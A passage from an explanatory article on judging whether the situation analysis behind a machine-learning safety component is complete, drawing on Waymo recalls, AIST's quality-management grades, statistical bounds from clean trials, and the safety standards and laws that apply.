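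Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so these incidents don't prove that it failed. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company on 24 November whether it would do so and whether it had a software fix.

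NHTSA's query of November 2026, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is stronger evidence that the correction was incomplete. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

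Neither statement is enough to tell how much the correction helped. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, but the period after it lasted almost a year. If 40 of 100 incidents had happened in those eight weeks and 60 in the next 50, the weekly rate would have dropped from 5 to 1.2, even though most incidents came after the update. Citations are also a weak measure because someone has to see the car and report it. Still, incidents continued after the update, so the correction did not remove the problem.

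Some later incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA intends to identify. In a December 2025 request for information, NHTSA separately listed passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, one that is doing so, one that is finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. A test that ends once the car has stopped would cover only the start of this sequence, and would miss a car that waits correctly for ten seconds and then leaves before the bus has finished.

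### Closed freeway lanes

A recall over freeway construction zones involves both a failure to recognise the situation and a wrong priority. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes under construction.

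Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that did not recognise the construction zone, or that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It does not name the other hazards. One possibility is that a car moved over to avoid a slow vehicle in its lane and the software treated a gap between two cones as free space. This could happen if the software registered each cone only as a small obstacle and not, as a person would, as part of a line that nobody may cross.

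After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it warned its cars of closures. The Bay Area events followed within a month, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

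Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes after the June remedy. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo reported eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass police cars on Highway 280 while officers were slowing traffic.

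Waymo then suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To return to California's freeways, it has to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall related to closed freeway lanes, without a final remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, as reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Rivers and Hale, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system. The November recall also includes the sixth. Somebody probably copied the older number.

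Waymo reported 13 freeway events in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May, and 11 in October and November. Without the distance driven on freeways in each period, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update reduced the rate of these events. The update did not cover every way a lane can be closed.

The two recalls also use different words. The June recall concerns "construction zones" and the November recall "closed freeway lanes", which is broader, because police can close a lane without a cone or a worker in sight. A team that starts from the broader term could write down three attributes:

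- how people mark the closure: a sign on the ramp, cones, or police vehicles
- where the car would enter: from a ramp or from the next lane
- whether there is another hazard in the car's own lane: yes or no

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, few enough for AIST to recommend treating each as a separate case. The Phoenix events belong to the combinations with a sign and a ramp, and the Bay Area events to those with cones and the next lane. Because of the third attribute, the team would test the cones with and without a competing hazard, and so check how the system prioritizes the cones as well as whether it recognizes them.

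### An instruction from an officer the car could no longer see

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, over intersections where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed.

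The software could evidently follow an officer's directions, so the team had considered that situation but had probably missed the variant in which a lorry passes between the officer and the car. A collection of single images would not test this variant, even if it contained thousands of officers, some of them partly hidden, because the right action depends on what the officer signalled a few seconds earlier.

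A requirement for this variant has to specify how long an instruction lasts. An instruction to stop could remain in force until the officer gives a new one, but then the car might wait forever if the officer has left. The engineers therefore also have to decide when an instruction lapses and what the car should check before it moves.

### Crash rates and rare omissions

These cases do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Rivers reports the company's claim, from September 2026, that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Waymo's published comparison for 127 million miles up to September 2025 showed about 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. These differences are large, though Waymo makes the comparisons itself, and the results depend on how well its human benchmark matches the roads its cars drive on.

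The recalls covered failures that the crash rate does not measure. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases or the closed-lane events, so none of them raised its crash rate. A car could pass every stopped school bus for a month and still have a low crash rate, provided no child stepped out. The average also gives little information about any single rare situation, just as a recogniser can be over 99 per cent accurate and still misread every signal in snow.

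A fairer comparison would be between the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally and the share that human drivers do. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this, but the company did not include the figures in its report.

An accident can happen in a situation that the analysis covered. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Most analyses of urban driving include children running out from behind parked cars. The engineers may have considered the situation fully and chosen a speed at which the car could not always stop in time, as happened in one of the scenarios in the SMIRK safety case. If so, listing more situations would not settle whether that speed was acceptable,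 which is a question about risk.

### Telling the omissions apart

The four kinds of omission leave different traces in operation, and different steps of the analysis could have revealed them.

| What was missing | Typical sign in operation | Analysis step that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A situation | The software has no suitable category for what it meets, or the place of use lacks something the system needs | Negate each assumption, go through published lists of conditions, and visit the place of use |
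| A response | The software detects the condition, but the system acts unsafely | For each listed situation, specify the action and ask how each command could be unsafe |
| A variant | The system handles the usual form and fails on another | Divide the attribute more finely and test combinations, including changes over time |
| A priority | The system follows one sensible requirement and violates another | Compare requirements that demand opposite actions, and decide which comes first |

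The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A team that has missed a variant usually needs more data. After the flood in San Antonio, more images of water would not have been enough, because the software had already detected the water. For the school buses, Waymo had to change which aim took precedence, because a model that recognised every stop arm would still have driven past the buses.

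A system with 200 requirements has 19,900 pairs of requirements, which is too many to compare. But only requirements that call for opposite actions can conflict in the way they did at the school buses. If 15 of the 200 can make the car stop or wait and 10 can make it move, the team has to check 150 pairs to see whether the conditions for both requirements can be true at once. "Wait for a school bus" and "do not obstruct a school bus" would be one of the first pairs to attract attention, because both concern the same vehicle.

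How a missed situation is classified depends on what the team had written down. A police car slowing traffic is a new situation if the team had listed only construction zones, but a variant if it had listed closed lanes. Outsiders rarely know which list a company used, so they can classify its omissions only tentatively. Naming the right step is also much easier after an incident than before one.

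The school-bus case shows how a careful team could compare two requirements and still miss a conflict between them. If Waymo's engineers had made this comparison in early 2025, they might have concluded, correctly at the time, that the software never treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and stopped investigating. The new prediction method then made that conclusion false. To catch the conflict, they would have had to record the assumption behind that conclusion and check it again when they changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users.

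## Judging whether the analysis is sufficient

At some point, the developers have to stop looking for situations and start collecting data. An assessor, who may work for a certification body or another department of the same company, then has to agree that they looked hard enough. Neither has a complete list of situations to compare with the developers' list, but they can check which steps the developers took, estimate from trial data how much remains unseen, and compare the result with what standards and laws require.

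### AIST's three levels of analysis

AIST grades the analysis as Lv 1, Lv 2 or Lv 3, and the component's safety level determines the minimum grade. The requirements are practically the same in the first, third and fourth editions.

| Grade | Minimum for safety level | What developers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv 1 | 0.1 | Examine the main causes of a possible loss of quality and choose attributes to match | The causes |
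| Lv 2 | 0.2 | Analyse the risks of the whole system reasonably systematically, decide which ones need a countermeasure, find the related attributes, and study what makes the environment hard to learn | The analyses, and how the team arrived at its attributes and values |
| Lv 3 | 1 | Everything in Lv 2, plus a search of their own and other people's earlier work, and a method such as fault tree analysis | Also what the team took from earlier work, what it left out and why, and the results of the fault tree |

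For the traffic-light recogniser, a Lv 1 record could be a page stating that low sun and fog are the main dangers and that both are on the list. At Lv 2, the team would start from the vehicle and record what happens if the recogniser reports green for a red signal or reports red too late, which of these errors the radar override catches, and which attributes matter for the errors it misses. At Lv 3, the team would also have to show that it had read earlier studies of signal recognition and explain why it didn't adopt some of their conditions.

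These are requirements for activities and documents. AIST sets no minimum number of attributes, and a team can satisfy Lv 3 with a poor fault tree. From Lv 2 onwards, though, an assessor can see the reasoning behind the list of attributes. Without that reasoning, the assessor can't tell whether the team considered hills and rejected them or never thought of them.

The safety level depends on how serious the harm could be and whether people can prevent it. In the third edition, AIST assigns level 1 to a minor injury that nobody can prevent, 0.2 if a supervisor can prevent it, and 0.1 if a person checks or operates everything. A similar table covers financial damage, so a component that can't hurt anyone may still need Lv 2. It may also need Lv 2 if a contract requires fixed performance figures.

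In the first edition, AIST promised additional requirements for safety levels 2 to 4 but didn't name any. They were still missing from the third edition, and in AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), the fourth edition, they remain a matter for future consideration. A course notice from May 2026, AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026), mentions no edition after the fourth. (For readers without Japanese, Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2025), from the country's AI Safety Institute, outlines the fourth edition's quality properties in English.)

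The gap matters little for levels 3 and 4, which AIST does not expect developers to assign to a learned component. It matters more for level 2, which AIST assigns, for example, where an error could permanently disable someone and a supervisor could prevent the injury. Developers of such a component must meet at least Lv 3 and agree with their assessor on what else is needed. They could add a second analysis by people who haven't seen the first, or require three-way coverage for the most serious risks.

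The chapter on assessment forms in AIST's Reference Guide is more cautious. It limits learned components to safety level 0.2 because AIST did not consider the technology of 2022 reliable enough for a higher level. A company that adopts this limit would never need Lv 3 for safety reasons, but it would have to reduce all larger risks by other means.

### A completed record for a driver-assistance camera

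The Reference Guide contains a worked record for a fictional camera module in a car. The car has adaptive cruise control, and a driver supervises it at all times. The main entries are as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Detect road users, signals and signs, and recognise the weather and type of road, so that other software can warn the driver |
| Operating domain | Urban and suburban roads in the United States, in all weather and lighting |
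| Exclusions | Places with very different traffic rules, later changes to the rules, higher speeds |
| Assumptions | Public driving videos contain a wide variety of conditions, including the dangerous ones, and there is enough light for a person to recognise every object |
| Data examined | 13 public collections, of which only BDD100K has both weather labels and boxes around objects |
| Gaps found in the trial | No label for lighting, and few images of fog, petrol stations or trains |
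| Change to the attributes | Brightness added |
| Combinations | 375 pairs of values, of which the team selects 63 for performance limits, with at least 100 images each |

A reader of this record can find out why brightness is on the list. The customer wanted the module to work in all lighting, the trial revealed that the data had no label for it, and the team therefore calculated brightness from the red, green and blue values of the pixels:

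L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

An assessor would still have good reasons to return the record. One is that the safety level is inconsistent. The customer asks for ASIL D, the highest grade in ISO 26262, which applies when drivers can hardly prevent the harm. The team translates this into AIST's level 4, but in the same table it describes the harm as a severe injury that people can avoid by monitoring, which would be level 1 according to AIST's own table. In a footnote, AIST states that the level should be below 1, because other parts of the car have to ensure most of the safety. Depending on which level is right, the team needs Lv 2, Lv 3 or a set of requirements that AIST has not written.

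Other footnotes describe gaps in the labels. BDD100K labels only ten kinds of object, so a model trained on it can't detect other kinds lying on the road. It also has no labels for uphill and downhill stretches, which restrict the camera's view, or for hatched road markings. AIST warns that each gap will hinder the module in reaching its safety goal. A team that starts from an existing dataset's labels can easily inherit its omissions.

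The counts are a better part of the record because they show where data are missing. Of the 63 pairs, 24 have fewer than 100 images. Nine of these combine a tunnel with a type of weather or time of day, and the team sensibly decides to treat tunnels as a single case. That leaves 15 of 54 pairs below the 100-image limit, including every pair with fog, which appears in only about 130 images.

There are 27 images of fog in residential areas, and the trial model detected no people or bicycles in them. The team sets a target of 60 per cent accuracy for every kind of object except trains and trucks, because it assumes that neither is allowed in residential areas. This domain assumption is false, since refuse lorries enter residential areas. The team also proposes to remove images in which nothing is visible, because accuracy on them is low. If it removed them from the test data too, the score would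 rise without any improvement in the module.

AIST also publishes a spreadsheet with forms for planning and recording the process. In the Reference Guide, AIST advises teams to write down as many candidate attributes as possible, so that they can return to a rejected one if the model later performs poorly. An entry for the traffic-light recogniser might read:

- Value: snow, under the attribute "weather".
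- Origin: published list of operating conditions, confirmed by Tokyo weather records.
- Decision: list it, because errors in snow could raise the total by about 40 per cent.
- Excluded: snow in summer, which the vehicle treats as a reason to stop.
- Rejected: depth of snow on the road, because it does not change how a lamp looks. The braking team handles it.
- Reopen if: a test in snow exceeds the error limit, or the company extends the service to northern Japan.

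Teams are most likely to omit the last line. Without it, nobody knows which later events would make the decision wrong.

### What a clean trial proves

Trial data can give the developers some idea of what their analysis missed. The limit of 3/n for staged releases comes from a short calculation. Suppose a vehicle completes n trips without a failure, each trip fails with the same probability p, and the trips are independent. The chance of n clean trips is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

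(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. In a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week, that would be 150 failures a week. To lower this upper bound to one in a million, the team would need 3 million trips without a failure. For n trips, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n if one failure occurs, and to 6.3/n if two occur.

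The bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the trial, not to each condition separately. If the recogniser reads 10,000 images without an error, the overall bound is 0.03 per cent. But if only 41 of those images show snow, the bound for snow is about 7 per cent.

Test images are often not independent either, as with the images of the taxiway sign. If 10,000 images come from 100 drives, and the system either succeeds on every image from a drive or fails on every one, the team has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 per cent.

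The team also has to set n in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3 per cent and the team runs blocks of 1,000 trips until one has no failures. Each block has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures by luck. After 14 blocks, the chance that at least one had no failures is about 51 per cent, even if the team changed nothing between blocks.

### Estimating the share of unseen situations

A trial with no failures may simply have missed the dangerous situations. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this. It gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that has not occurred before:

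P(new kind) ≈ N₁/N

Here N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If a team classifies 10,000 trips by the most unusual situation on each, and 40 kinds of situation occur only once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

Removing one trip from the data at random shows why. For 40 of the 10,000 trips, the remaining data would contain no example of the same kind. A randomly chosen trip therefore has a 0.4 per cent chance of being new compared with all the others, and the next trip should have nearly the same chance. At 500,000 trips a week, about 2,000 would involve something that did not occur in the trial.

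Most of these may be harmless, so it helps to repeat the calculation for dangerous kinds alone. If the vehicle behaved hazardously in 2 of the 40, the estimate for unseen hazardous kinds is 0.02 per cent, or 100 trips a week. That figure is very rough because it rests on two events. For the overall estimate, the standard error is approximately

√(N₁(1 − N₁/N) + 2N₂) / N

where N₂ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. With N₂ = 15, this is 0.08 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 0.24 and 0.56 per cent.

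A single rare situation will usually escape a trial altogether. If it arises once in 100,000 trips, the chance of not meeting it in 10,000 trips is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

or about 90 per cent. Yet a fleet making 500,000 trips a week will meet it about five times a week. The team would need 300,000 test trips for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it even once.

Now suppose there are 100 such situations. The trial will find about 10 of them, nearly all exactly once, and miss about 90. The missed situations together occur on roughly 0.09 per cent of trips, or 450 trips a week. The Good-Turing estimate gives the same figure, because about nine kinds of situation are seen exactly once in the trial's 10,000 trips. The team can therefore estimate how often unseen situations will occur, but it can't tell what they will be.

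This estimate, too, assumes that future trips take place in the same conditions as past ones. It can also mislead when a condition lasts for many consecutive trips. Suppose the trial lasts 100 days with 100 trips a day, and it snows throughout one day. Snow then occurs on 100 trips, so it does not count as a condition seen once, although the team has met only one snowfall. If three other conditions also lasted one day each, an estimate based on trips would exclude all four. An estimate based on days would include them and give a 4/100, or 4 per cent, chance of meeting a new condition the next day.

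The result also depends on how finely the team defines the kinds. If it groups snow, fog and hail as "bad weather", the kinds seen once merge into a common one, and the estimate can fall to zero without any more trips. If it includes the exact time and place in the definition, every trip is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. The team should therefore define the kinds before the trial, at the level of detail where it expects the vehicle's behaviour to differ.

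The team can check these assumptions against the next 10,000 trips. If the estimate is 0.4 per cent, about 40 of those trips should involve kinds missing from the first 10,000, so the team should find at most about 40 new kinds. If it finds 90, conditions have probably changed, or people have started to classify trips differently, and the team shouldn't use the earlier estimate to justify stopping.

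### What standards and laws demand

None of the main rules requires developers to list every situation. They differ in what developers have to show instead.

| Document | Status | What developers have to show about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Standard from 2022 | That the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous situations is acceptably low |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Provisional specification from December 2024 | That requirements for the AI system and its data follow from the safety of the vehicle, with an argument and evidence |
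| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Third edition from March 2023 | That the safety case deals with long lists of topics, or explains why a topic doesn't apply |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI | Technical report from January 2024, without binding requirements | Nothing specific, but it offers a way to judge how far existing safety standards fit a given AI technology |
| Guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA | Second concept paper from March 2024, followed by a formal proposal in November 2025 | That the operating domain of the learned component has defined parameters and ranges, and that the data cover it completely and representatively |
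| EU AI Act | Law in force since August 2024, with obligations starting in stages | For high-risk systems, that developers have analysed known and reasonably foreseeable risks and that the data are suitable for the purpose |

ISO and IEC also began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements on the subject of the 2024 report. Some of these documents are provisional or proposals, so developers should record which edition they used and check for a newer one before each assessment.

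The statistical bound is most directly useful under ISO 21448, where developers set a criterion for acceptable risk and then a validation target. If they accept one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres and rely on driving alone, they would need 30 million kilometres without such an event to support that rate. In practice, they combine driving with simulation and analysis, and the assessor has to judge whether the simulated situations are realistic and include the relevant ones.

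UL 4600 helps more with topics a team might forget, because the team has to respond to each applicable prompt and can't silently omit a listed topic. The prompts help little with topics that the standard also misses, so UL 4600 also relies on indicators that reveal false assumptions once the product is in use.

Under EASA's approach, an assessor checks whether the data is complete relative to the operating domain the applicant has defined. This check can be quite precise, but it covers only the parameters that someone has listed.

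The EU AI Act requires data to be complete only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's intended purpose. After an accident, people will often dispute what was foreseeable. A pedestrian crossing away from a crossing is clearly foreseeable, but a particular conflict between two software functions may not be. Most of the Act's requirements also do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU is to take them into account in separate legislation for those products. For AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, the original text set a start date of August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to August 2028, so developers need to check the current text for the date that applies to them.

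AIST's grades describe the steps of the analysis in more detail than most of these rules but are less specific about how much risk may remain. A team can use them together, for instance by following Lv 3 to list the situations and ISO 21448 to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### An assessor's sequence of questions

Before reading the team's list, the assessor should spend a few hours writing an independent one. Suppose the team lists 60 relevant situations and the assessor lists 20, of which 16 are also on the team's list. The team found 16 of 20, or 80 per cent, of a sample it didn't choose. If this share holds generally, there are about 60/0.8 = 75 situations, and 15 are missing from the team's list. Four of these are on the assessor's list and 11 are on neither. The true total is probably higher, because the team and the assessor have read the same standards and tend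 to overlook the same situations.

The assessor can then work through these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one makes the later answers less meaningful.

1. What harm can the component contribute to, and who could prevent it? The answer determines the safety level and therefore how thorough the analysis has to be. The driver-assistance record would already fail here.
2. Where did the attributes come from? The assessor can pick three harmful outcomes and trace each one to attributes, then pick three attributes and ask where the team found them. If all of them come from the labels of one data set, nobody has searched.
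3. What did the team reject or exclude, and on what evidence? Somebody who knows the place of use should look at the exclusions.
4. What must the system do in each listed situation, and which requirement takes precedence when two conflict?
5. Does every case have enough data, and does the model meet its limit in each case as well as on average? For high-risk cases, the fourth edition of AIST's guideline also has developers at the strictest grade link the component's requirements to tests of the whole system and monitor how many cases those tests cover.
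6. How much do the trial data suggest is still unseen? The assessor should ask what counted as one observation, when the team defined the kinds, and whether the trial took place in the conditions in which the system will operate.
7. What will protect people in a situation that is on nobody's list? A check that uses the same camera as the model is a weak answer.
8. What has changed since the analysis? AIST observes that work with real data often leads teams to refine their requirements, and that they easily overlook inconsistencies after several such rounds. The assessor should compare the dates of the attribute list, the labelling rules, the model and the tests.

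A team can fail this assessment by doing too little or too much. These are common signs of each:

| Too little detail | Too much detail |
|---|---|
| The attributes match the labels of an existing data set exactly | Many cases contain few images or none |
| The record contains no rejected candidates | People who label the same image often choose different values |
| Errors within one case cluster in a recognisable condition | Neighbouring values have the same error rate and require the same action |
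| Most failures in trials lead to a new attribute | The team can't update the list before the next model is ready |

Test results can help a team decide whether to divide a value such as "snow" into "light snow" and "heavy snow". If the recogniser misreads 2 of 1,000 signals in light snow and 3 of 1,000 in heavy snow, the team gains nothing from separating the two unless the vehicle has to behave differently in each. If it misreads 2 of 1,000 in light snow and 30 of 1,000 in heavy snow, an average for all snow would hide the higher error rate in heavy snow.

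One record can have both faults. The Reference Guide's second example is a system that inspects metal castings for defects. The customer requires it to work with different camera brands and resolutions, but AIST's example has only four attributes: whether the casting is defective, and the brightness, contrast and exposure of the image. The camera's brand is not among them. The example then divides brightness, contrast and exposure into ten ranges each, which gives 1,000 combinations. There are 715 test images, so at least 285 combinations have no test image.
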